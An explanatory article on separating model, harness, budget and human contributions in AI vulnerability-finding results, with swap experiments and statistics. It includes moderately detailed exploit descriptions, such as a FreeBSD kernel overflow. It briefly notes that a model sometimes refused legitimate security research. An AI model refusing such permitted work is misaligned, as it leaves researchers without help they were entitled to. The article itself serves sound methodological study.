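# Separating harness and model contributions in AI vulnerability-finding results

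## What goes into an AI-found vulnerability

AI vulnerability finding is the use of large language models, programs trained on text to read and write prose and code, to search software for security flaws. It came into practical use in 2025 and 2026, when companies reported hundreds and then thousands of flaws, some in code that people had audited for decades. A language model cannot produce such a result on its own. It needs another program to give it the source code and run the commands it writes, a way to check its guesses, and enough money for many attempts. People also choose what to search and decide which findings are worth a maintainer's time.

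A count of flaws is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability until the other contributions have been separated out. If the results depend mostly on the model, anyone who gains access to it, including attackers, can expect similar results. If they depend mostly on the surrounding program, a cheaper model may work as well, and restricting access to the expensive one protects less than it seems to.

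### Terms

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Many bugs do not meet this definition. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. The underlying bug dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reworked the code.

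An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. The effect can range from a crash that proves the flaw exists (a "proof of concept") to full control of someone else's machine. Getting from a crash to full control takes a great deal of skilled work, and much of the argument over AI systems is about that work.

A publicly known flaw typically gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, authorised organisations assign one identifier to each specific vulnerability so that different parties know they are discussing the same thing. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the same purpose. This makes CVEs convenient to count, but the count lags behind discovery. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, maintainers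 had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

The *model* is the trained language model alone, which takes in text and code and puts out text, including requests to use a tool. The *harness* is the program around it. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, the harness is the system that processes inputs, orchestrates the tool calls and returns results. Many publications say "scaffold" instead. A model running inside a harness is an *agent*, and Anthropic's engineers note that anyone who tests an agent is testing both together. (An "evaluation harness", confusingly, is something else: the infrastructure that sets an agent its tasks and grades the answers.)

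In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) separate out one more component, the *playbook*. It consists of written audit procedures and security knowledge, such as which parts of a program to inspect first, when to stop looking and start testing, and what evidence is needed to report a finding. They define the harness as the means of executing the audit and the playbook as its method. In their tests, a better playbook raised one agent's working exploits from 4 to 23 with the same model and harness.

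An *oracle*, finally, is an automatic check that a reported flaw is real.

### One hunt, from start to finish

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security firm AISLE, describes AI security work as a chain of quite different tasks: scanning a large codebase for places worth examining, detecting what is wrong there, sorting true reports from false ones, writing a patch and, sometimes, constructing an exploit. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview describes a hunt that included nearly all of these tasks and used a very simple harness. The hunt found a 17-year-old flaw, now CVE-2026-4747, in the part of the FreeBSD operating system that lets other machines reach its files over a network.

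People first chose to search FreeBSD. Anthropic's staff put the source code and a running copy of the software in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. The model then rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. The harness started with the highest-rated files and gave each agent a different one, which kept hundreds of agents from all reporting the same bug. The model produced the ratings, but people had the idea of rating files, which is a small piece of what Wang and colleagues call a playbook.

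On large codebases, this first stage can decide the outcome. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. It estimates that one session of an ordinary coding agent can usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository before its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, fills up. Cloudflare therefore built a harness in which one agent maps the code and draws up tasks, and around fifty others hunt at the same time, each with a single class of attack and a hint about where to look. Later stages merge duplicates and trace whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from outside. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to help build and tailor this harness, which blurs the line between the harness's contribution and the model's.

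Anthropic's agents ran in Claude Code, the company's general-purpose coding tool, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked them to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code and formed guesses. In FreeBSD, it found a function that copies data from an incoming packet into a 128-byte buffer, starting 32 bytes in, which leaves room for 96 bytes. The only check on the data's length allows up to 400 bytes, so an attacker can write as many as 304 bytes past the end of the buffer, over memory that controls what the kernel, the core of the operating system, does next. Spotting this is the model's job, provided the harness has already given it the right file. This is a large assumption, and AISLE's experiments rely on it because they gave models the vulnerable function directly.

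The agent then has to check its guess. It can run the program, add debugging code and try again, and it must finish with either a statement that no bug exists or a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it. For flaws that corrupt memory, the harness adds a very good oracle, AddressSanitizer, which detects when a running program reads or writes memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues give this ease of checking as one reason for concentrating on memory bugs. They had earlier sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and every one turned out to be real. They acknowledge that they lose this near-perfect validation for flaws such as a login page that admits the wrong person, which doesn't cause a crash or trigger a comparable alert. A low rate of false positives is therefore partly due to the oracle and may not carry over to targets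 without one.

To filter for severity, another Mythos Preview agent then received each bug report with a request to confirm that it was "real and interesting", which filtered out valid bugs that would affect almost nobody. Professional human triagers validated the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. These contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports and came within one level of it on 98%. This agreement is impressive, but the contractors saw only reports that had passed the earlier filters, so the figures describe the pipeline more than the model's unaided judgement.

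For FreeBSD, the prompt also asked the agents to write exploits so that staff could submit the worst bugs first. Severity was hard to judge without an exploit. Someone reading the code might assume that a stack canary, a guard value that reveals this sort of overflow, would block the attack. The compiler had left the canary out because of how the programmer declared the buffer, and this was discovered only through the attempt to exploit the bug. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes but only 200 were usable, so Mythos Preview split it across six requests to the server. The finished exploit gives an attacker with no account on the machine full control of it. According to Carlini and colleagues, no person took part after the initial prompt.

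Even this simple recipe involves more than a bare model. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had described a similar exercise with Opus 4.6 as a test of its "out-of-the-box" capabilities, with no custom harness and no special instructions. But the model still had a virtual machine, debuggers, fuzzers (tools that feed a program random inputs), and crash detection to sort its guesses. Human researchers validated the first round of findings and wrote the patches by hand.

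### Credit as a difference

The useful way to ask about credit is as a counterfactual: what would the search have found if someone had replaced this one part and left everything else unchanged? The philosopher Robert Northcott worked out the general form of that question for biology, where people argue over genes and environment in much the same way. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, defines the efficacy of a cause C for an effect E, in simplified notation, as

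E(C & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where W stands for the background conditions, which must stay appropriately constant, and C₀ is a baseline, the thing that would have been there in place of C. The value depends on the baseline. Kicking a ball makes one difference compared with leaving it alone and another compared with throwing it.

How much a model contributes also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits and got two successes in several hundred attempts. When it reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181. The new model accounts for nearly all of these if the baseline is Opus 4.6, but for none if the baseline is a rival model that would also have produced 181, even though the exploits are the same. Northcott gives a similar example, in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands ready to fire if Holmes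 does not. It is true both that Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting and that it made none compared with Watson shooting, because these are answers to different questions.

It is also difficult to say what share of a finding is due to the model, because the model and the harness depend on each other. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrates the problem with two men building a wall, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If both men lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin calls it absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Models and harnesses are like the second pair. The search finds nothing without a model or without a harness to deliver the code, so if we measure each one's contribution by what is lost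 when it is removed, each gets all the credit.

Naming a less drastic baseline helps, but it does not always yield a single share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each search the same code for real flaws, first with a bare prompt and then in a full harness:

| | Bare prompt | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 | 6 |
| Newer model | 3 | 10 |

Upgrading both the model and the harness raises the count from 2 to 10, a gain of 8. Upgrading the model first adds 1 flaw, and upgrading the harness then adds 7. Upgrading the harness first adds 4, and upgrading the model then adds another 4. The model's share of the gain is one eighth or one half depending on the order, and both calculations are correct. The newer model alone adds 1 flaw and the newer harness alone adds 4. The remaining 3, called the *interaction*, turn up only with both upgrades, so they belong to the combination.

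Much of the public dispute of 2026 arises because the two sides use different baselines. Anthropic credited the model. Carlini and colleagues wrote of a "substantial leap" that had come from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called Mythos Preview's exploit-writing "a step-change over previous frontier models". Fort replied within days of the April announcement that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model" (a moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy), and said Anthropic's recipe looked very close to what AISLE and others already ran with several model families. But Anthropic's clearest numbers come from comparing Mythos Preview with its own predecessors at building exploits, while Fort's evidence concerns cheap models recognising a flaw after something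 else has narrowed the search. He also grants that Mythos Preview stands apart in inventing ways to deliver a difficult exploit. On a web forum, Fort made the stronger claim that Mythos was not significantly better at finding unknown flaws than much cheaper models fine-tuned for the task and placed in a great harness, but that comparison changes the model and the harness at once. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, since AISLE's business is its analysis system, while Anthropic sells access to its models and, as The New Stack reported, has launched a code-scanning product called Claude Security.

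Published results combine the effects of four inputs: the model, the harness (usually including a playbook), the budget and human help. Budget is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's search of the OpenBSD operating system took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most critical was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a clear jump in the ability to build exploits, but could not establish how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. This was because the model's arrival coincided with a surge in spending on the search for vulnerabilities, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic's programme for defenders.

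Human help can make up for a weaker model. An independent security company had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with people guiding it, while Mythos Preview did so without guidance. People did help with part of Mythos Preview's browser attacks. The model found the flaws and chained them into a first exploit by itself, and Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make the result more severe. In one case, the final exploit let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel when a victim visited a web page.

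## Changing the model while the harness stays fixed

The most direct way to measure what a model contributes is a *model swap*: run one model in a harness, put another in its place, and change nothing else. In Northcott's notation, the swap measures

E(new model & W) − E(old model & W)

where W now stands for the harness, the budget and the human help. The difference is due to the models only if W really did stay the same, and keeping it the same takes some care.

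### Running a swap

Both models have to search the same version of the code, usually the last one before the developers fixed a known flaw, because the tester can then check their findings against the fix. The prompt must match word for word, since a hint about what to look for can improve the results as much as a better model would. Both models also need the same tools and the same internet access, because a model that is online might look the flaw up.

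Limits on time and text are harder to hold equal. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and prices differ greatly between models. If a tester allows two models the same number of tokens, running the more expensive one costs more. With equal budgets, the cheaper model can make more attempts. Either choice is defensible, but the first compares what the models find using the same amount of text, and the second compares what they find for the same money.

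Finally, the tester uses the same grader, the person or program that decides what counts as a find, for every model. Each model then attempts every flaw, preferably several times. The tester records the outcome for each flaw, because totals alone don't show whether two models with ten finds each found the same ten flaws or twenty different ones.

Even a perfect swap compares the models in only one harness. In the invented table in the previous section, the newer model found 1 more flaw than the older one with a bare prompt and 4 more in the full harness. A tester who ran the swap in only one of these settings could not predict the difference in the other.

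### Twenty-one logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) is a detailed recent example. A logic bug occurs when software breaks an invariant, an implicit rule about how it should work. For instance, decompressing a compressed file should return the original. AddressSanitizer is little help with such bugs, so Anthropic's researchers needed another way to grade the answers.

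The researchers used bugs that developers had already fixed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, lists 21 of them, disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression tool zstd, and one in the compression tool Brotli. The model received the unpatched source code but not the patch. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a bug counted as rediscovered if any input made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the broken rule. That is probably right in most cases, though allowing 1,000 inputs leaves some room for luck. Each method had three runs at each bug and needed to succeed in only one.

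The study varied three things: the search technique, the information given to the model, and the model itself. There were four techniques. In agentic code review, an agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and tests the guess. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue step by step that the code obeys its rules, and a step that fails points to a bug. Symbolic execution runs the program on algebraic symbols in place of actual values, to work out which inputs lead where. The fourth technique was fuzzing with checks that the model supplied. In the blind setting the model had to infer the rule from the code, while in the informed setting the researchers stated it. With Claude Mythos 5, the number of bugs rediscovered out of 21 was:

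| Technique | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

According to Pogorelec, the model found the 13 bugs listed under symbolic execution while reading the source code, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them. Most of the credit therefore belongs to the model's reading, even though the row is named after the tool.

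The researchers ran nine models using only blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered 1 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports a score of 13 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 scored 11 with the same technique and setting. Because the technique stayed the same, the rise from 1 to 15 is good evidence that newer models are much better at this task. For comparison, telling Mythos 5 which rule was broken raised its code-review score by 9, almost as much as the 10-bug difference between Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.2.

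Some of the rise may come from models remembering bugs. Most public bugs have published reports and patches, and a model trained on these could recognise a bug without working it out. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any source code. Antipov reports that the newer models did remember some of them, which inflates their scores and exaggerates the improvement. The check may also miss some memories, because a model that cannot recall a bug from a question might still recognise it on seeing the code. A more cautious comparison would exclude every bug that any model remembered.

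New bugs are evidence that recall does not explain all of the results, because a model cannot have memorised a bug that nobody had reported. The researchers also searched current software, and the proof technique found more than a hundred violations in the eBPF verifier, the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before letting them run. One of these, CVE-2026-98041, had been there since 2020 and allowed an ordinary local user to gain higher privileges. But this search did not swap one model for another, so it shows that the method works on current code but not how much a newer model adds.

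The benchmark can also undercount the bugs a model finds. Antipov reports that the runs on old code, across all the models and methods, found 316 different bugs outside the set of 21. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is passing the other 127 to developers. A model that missed the target but found a different, real bug got no credit for it. The score measures only recall on the 21 bugs, so a model with a low score may still have found other bugs in the same code.

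### Is the difference real?

With 21 bugs, a gap of two or three between two models could easily be chance. The standard way to check is McNemar's test (1947), which compares two conditions applied to the same subjects. Here the subjects are the bugs and the conditions are the models.

Suppose two models each search for the same 50 flaws, with these results (the 14 and the 2 are a split from the benchmark VulnBench 2.0, and the other two numbers are invented):

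| | Model B finds it | Model B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A finds it** | 20 | 14 |
| **Model A misses it** | 2 | 14 |

Model A found 34 flaws and Model B found 22. The 20 flaws that both found and the 14 that both missed say nothing about which model is better. That leaves the 16 flaws on which they disagree. If the models were equally good, each of the 16 would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour A as B. Sixteen tosses can come out in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. B wins none of them in 1 way, exactly one in 16 ways and exactly two in 120 ways, so the chance that B wins two or fewer is

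(1 + 16 + 120) / 65,536 = 137 / 65,536 ≈ 0.0021

An equally lopsided result in B's favour would have been just as surprising, so the usual practice is to double the figure. This gives p ≈ 0.004: two equally good models would produce a split this uneven about four times in a thousand. (A common shortcut squares the difference and divides by the sum, 12² / 16 = 9, which corresponds to a p of about 0.003. The exact count is safer when the numbers are small.)

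Pairing the results by flaw makes the test more sensitive, because much of the variation in such experiments comes from some flaws being harder than others, and pairing removes it. If the tester treated 34 out of 50 and 22 out of 50 as results from separate sets of flaws, the usual test would give a p-value of about 0.016.

In the logic-bug study, only the large differences are statistically significant by this test. Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Mythos 5.2 found 15, so the split is 14 to 0 if Mythos 5.2 also found Sonnet 4.5's bug and 15 to 1 if it didn't. In both cases p is below 0.001. Opus 5.5 found 13 bugs, so the split most favourable to Mythos 5.2 is 2 to 0. Two coin tosses agree half the time, so p is at least 0.5. The blind lead of code review over proofs, 11 to 8, is not significant either, with a p of at least 0.25.

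Total counts sometimes aren't enough to tell whether the difference between two models is statistically significant. Mythos 5 found 11 bugs and Opus 4.5 found 5. If the 11 include all 5, the split among bugs that only one model found is 6 to 0, and p is 0.03. If the two models found entirely different bugs, the split is 11 to 5, and p is 0.21. The practical reason to publish results flaw by flaw is that they show how much the two sets overlap.

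McNemar's test assumes that the flaws are independent, but nine of the 21 are in SQLite. A model that knows SQLite well might gain several of them at once, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Firefox: one comparison, two bugs

Independence is a much bigger problem in the best-known model swap of 2026, a Firefox test in which Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 had earlier written two. The test measures only exploitation, because Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws and each run began with a crash given to the model.

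*claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes the set-up as 250 trials, five for each of 50 categories of crash in the browser's JavaScript engine. The model worked in a container with a program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages. To succeed, the model had to get code of its own choosing to run. The imitation lacked some of the real browser's defences, including the sandbox that confines an attacker who has got that far, so a success in this test is only part of a real attack. Besides the 181 full successes, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers in 29 more trials, an important step towards an exploit.

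The original comparison was less controlled than a proper model swap, because Opus 4.6 made its attempts informally, before Anthropic turned the task into a benchmark. *Firefox 147*, a summary of that benchmark, reports that Opus 4.6 fully succeeded 0.8% of the time and Mythos Preview 72.4%. This gap is too wide for small differences in procedure to matter much.

Almost all of the 181 successful runs settled on the same two bugs as the best route to an exploit, whichever crash they started from, so the trials were closer to 250 attempts at one problem than to five attempts at each of 50. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

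The difference between the models is still real. Mythos Preview could reliably exploit two particularly suitable bugs, while Opus 4.6 had the same bugs available and almost never managed to use them. But Mythos Preview usually failed when those bugs were removed, so the 4.4% limits how far the result generalises. The 72.4% figure greatly overestimates its chance of exploiting an arbitrary Firefox crash.

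Carlini and colleagues ran a second, less well-known comparison that comes closer to discovery. They tested their models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that fuzzes widely used software, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. They graded each run by its worst crash, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

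How much better Mythos Preview is than the older models depends on the task. It did a little more than twice as well as they did on ordinary crashes, at the bottom of the ladder, and also reached the top, which they had not done at all. Its gain in Firefox exploits was roughly ninetyfold.

### Three models, one framework

Tests that swap models from different companies are rarer than tests that swap models from the same company. In November 2026, Echo, a software security vendor, published a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that all three searched the same versions of three popular open-source projects, using the same framework and validation process. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 potential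 issues by removing duplicates, false positives, unreachable code and behaviour that the projects document as intended. Of these 121 issues, 100 were reported by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

Echo concluded that asking which model is best is the wrong question, because different models find different things. That may be true, but the overlap in findings is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because three runs of a single model could produce almost the same counts. Suppose the code contains 288 issues and the model independently has a one-in-six chance of catching each one in each run. On average, three runs would find 100 issues exactly once, 20 twice and 1.3 all three times, which nearly matches Echo's counts of 100, 20 and 1.

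Some real issues are easier to find than others and would tend to recur, so repeated runs of a real model would probably overlap more than this. Smith (2026) notes in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that each model ran only once per project, so how much more is unknown. A second run of each model would have shown this. If two runs of Mythos 5.1 found mostly the same issues, and GLM-5.3 found very few of them, the difference would be between models. If the two Mythos 5.1 runs also had few issues in common, Echo mostly measured random variation between runs.

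Other work provides some evidence of real differences between models. In *beyond fable*, the security consultancy SRLabs compares four models on two codebases and finds that each caught different classes of vulnerability. Claude was strongest on architecture and GLM-5 on tracing how data moves through a program. Running a second model found more vulnerabilities, even when that model was much smaller.

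One of Echo's examples shows that models can miss the same flaw for different reasons. A 512-byte input could crash any service that used a certain popular package to add files to an archive. Mythos 5.1 found the flaw. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie, quoted by Smith, said that GLM-5.3 did not read the relevant code and that GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another type of attack. The swap counts both as misses by the model, although a harness that assigned every file to an agent might have led GLM-5.3 to find the flaw, and a different prompt might have done the same for GPT-5.6 Sol.

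The 121 are also potential issues, and Echo did not confirm them all. It tried to exploit the 55 that the models rated High or Critical. Thirteen did not work, 11 worked but did much less damage than reported, and 31 kept their rating. GLM-5.3, one of the three models under test, wrote the exploits. Using the same grader for all three models is correct procedure, but a grader that cannot exploit a subtle finding will mark it as false, and Echo found GLM-5.3 the least reliable of the three at judging what was exploitable.

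The search cost about $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos 5.1 had the most validated findings overall, but the price of its search would have covered about 13 more searches with GLM-5.3. Echo's test compared the models on one pass each, so it doesn't show which would have found the most for $303.

### How swaps go wrong

A model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. Cloudflare's copy of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of generally available models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but it still sometimes pushed back on legitimate security research. Swapping that copy for a public model would therefore measure differences in restrictions as well as skill. Refusals should count when the goal is to measure what the public can do with a model, but they distort an estimate of what the model is capable of.

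Empty replies cause a similar problem. *Needles and haystacks*, from the code-scanning company Semgrep, reports eight attempts by a DeepSeek model to find a flaw in a single function, of which five missed it and three returned empty replies. An empty reply might be a refusal, a timeout or a connection fault. If the empty replies are excluded, the model scored zero out of five instead of zero out of eight, which is weaker evidence of inability. Grading can also hide partial work if only a finished exploit counts. Cloudflare found that models before Mythos Preview would often identify an interesting bug, explain why it mattered and then stop. Under that grading, such a model gets the same score as one that found nothing.

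Memorised answers affect more than the logic-bug study. Carlini and colleagues noticed that in a few cases Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs when asked to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, because its problems had leaked into training data and some of its tests were flawed (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

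One defence is to use flaws from after the models' training. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the personal blog *I've done some things*, takes nine bugs that its author believes are too recent for any of the tested models to have seen, and has the models search the unfixed code blind. Mythos found all nine bugs, so the set is reasonable for comparing other models with each other, but it can't show how they compare with Mythos because it excludes any bug that Mythos missed and another model would catch. The author also used Opus 4.7 to check that each bug was recognisable, which may tilt the set slightly towards bugs that suit Opus.

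Swapping models reveals little when a test is too easy. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's results, reports that it solved all 35 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark in every one of ten trials. No later model can improve on that score, so a swap between two strong models would show no difference, however unequal they were. CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing real vulnerabilities, still left room for improvement. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. The logic-bug study has the same problem as Cybench in its informed setting, where Mythos 5 scored 20 and 21 out of 21, so its blind setting is better for comparing models.

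With only three runs per model, one model can succeed every time and the other never by chance. Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* reports three runs each of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on flaws from Anthropic's announcement. Both models succeeded every time on FreeBSD and on Botan, a cryptography library. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 succeeded all three times and GPT-5.4 never did. Three successes can be distributed over six runs in 20 ways, and two of those give all three to one model, so equally good models would produce such a split one time in ten. No result from three runs per model could be stronger evidence of a difference.

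The hardest failure to detect is a harness that suits one model better than the other. Developers usually adjust prompts and tools until they work well with the model they have at hand, so a model swapped in later runs on instructions tuned for a different one. In SRLabs' comparison, Gemma4 did best at matching patterns line by line within a small set of files, while Qwen3.6 was better at broad coverage. A harness that supplies one file at a time would favor Gemma4, and one that gives the agent a whole repository would favor Qwen3.6. The two harnesses could produce opposite rankings, even though both comparisons would meet the rules above by changing only the model.

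## Changing the harness while the model stays fixed

The opposite experiment keeps the model and replaces the program around it. In a *whole-harness swap*, the tester runs one model on the same tasks in two harnesses and compares the results:

E(new harness & W) − E(old harness & W)

Here W stands for the model, the budget and the human help. A harness has many parts, including its standing instructions to the model, its tools, the way it trims a conversation that has grown too long, and its rule for when to stop. The swap changes all of them together, so it can show that the harness matters but not which part makes the difference.

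### The rerun as a yardstick

Some settings look like part of the harness but need to be the same across the harnesses being compared. Many models have an adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how long they think before acting, and two harnesses may set it differently by default. Internet access matters even more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested harnesses on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

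The tester also needs to know how much results vary when the same setup is run again. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source alternative OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model a command line. On 45 hard tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. These were bug-fixing tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to vulnerability finding, but testers there still need reruns, because without them they can easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the harness.

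Liu and Han did find some real harness effects, but one of them shows how little swapping the whole harness reveals about the cause. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate was 8 to 9 points below that of the other two harnesses. Judging by the logs, this was probably because of how OpenCode handled replies that hit the length limit. Claude Code told the model to continue after such a reply, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended this way, and all but one of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Someone who saw only the totals might have attributed the gap to OpenCode's tools or prompts, when the cause was probably one setting.

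### Swapping one general-purpose agent for another

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) reports a fairly clean comparison of harnesses on security tasks. The researchers ran GPT-5 in three command-line coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Pi. Each agent attempted 104 web-hacking challenges from the security company XBOW. Each challenge is a deliberately vulnerable website hiding a secret string, or flag, that the agent can reach only by breaking in. All three agents had the same reasoning effort, scoring rule and limit of $0.75 per challenge. The researchers planted a new random flag for every run so that a memorised one would be useless.

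These challenges are penetration tests, in which the agent attacks a running website from outside and does not have to search a large codebase for a flaw. A harness that is good at sending requests to a website may be mediocre at choosing which of several thousand files to read, so the results are weak evidence about source-code audits like the one that found the FreeBSD flaw.

Each agent attempted the full set twice:

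| Agent, all with GPT-5 | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex's lead on the first pass is statistically significant against both OpenCode (p = 0.015) and Pi (p = 0.023) by McNemar's test. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the harness. But much of the lead may come from persistence, because OpenCode and Pi stopped earlier on many of the challenges they failed. One pass with Codex cost about $28 and solved 70 challenges, while two passes with OpenCode cost about $24 and solved 67. At similar cost, Codex's lead over OpenCode shrinks from 13 challenges to 3.

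The second pass also shows that these results are noisy. Codex solved 70 challenges in each pass, but it solved 22 challenges in only one of the two. Pi fell from 58 to 46 with nothing changed, a drop as large as the first-pass gap between Pi and Codex.

*CyberGym-E2E* is closer to vulnerability discovery. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, gave agents the source code of real open-source projects, with a median size of more than 600,000 lines. The agent had to find a memory-safety flaw, write an input that triggers it and produce a patch. On the first 615 tasks, each attempt had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes:

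| Model | Harness | Triggered a crash | Also produced a working patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex | 30.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 29.6% | 22.6% |

The researchers wanted to separate the contributions of model and harness, but they ran only Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses. It triggered a crash on roughly 111 tasks in Claude Code and 57 in OpenHands, an open-source agent. That difference is too large to be chance, however many of those tasks the two runs had in common.

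The likely cause is that OpenHands tends to load entire files into the model's context, while Claude Code searches for a pattern and reads only the relevant lines. OpenHands therefore uses up its budget and context sooner. Raising Sonnet 4.5's budget from $5 to $10 in Claude Code increased its rate of full success only from 10.4% to 10.6%, so more money would probably not have helped much there. A larger budget might have helped in OpenHands, but the researchers report no run without the limit. Claude Code was better for Sonnet 4.5 at $10 per task, but the gap could be smaller at $50.

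The limit also distorts comparisons between the other pairs. More than half of Opus 4.5's runs stopped because they reached $10. When the researchers removed the limit, its rate of full success rose from 19.2% to 34.1%, which would move it from third place to first. They later tested newer models on an expanded set of 920 tasks. With the limit in place, GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 65.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 37.9%. Removing the limit for Opus 4.6 raised its score to 62.6%, nearly level with GPT-5.4's limited score.

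In *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), the harness affected token use more than accuracy. *VEX-Bench* gives agents 75 cases in which a project relies on outside code with a known vulnerability, and asks whether the vulnerability affects the project. This is triage, since the agent starts with the vulnerability's CVE identifier. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better in Codex than in OpenCode on every measure, but used more than twice as many tokens. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did about equally well in both, but used roughly four times as many tokens in Codex. Reasoning effort, not the harness, may explain part of this difference, because the researchers set Codex to its highest effort and left OpenCode's setting alone.

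### Specialised designs and the plain-agent baseline

Many research groups and companies build harnesses specifically for security work, with attack planners, long-term memory or teams of agents in different roles. Whether such a design works depends on what it replaces, as with any of Northcott's causes. The design gets credit for reading files and running commands, which any agent can do, if the baseline is a model with no tools, and for a year of progress in models if the baseline is a rival system that used last year's model.

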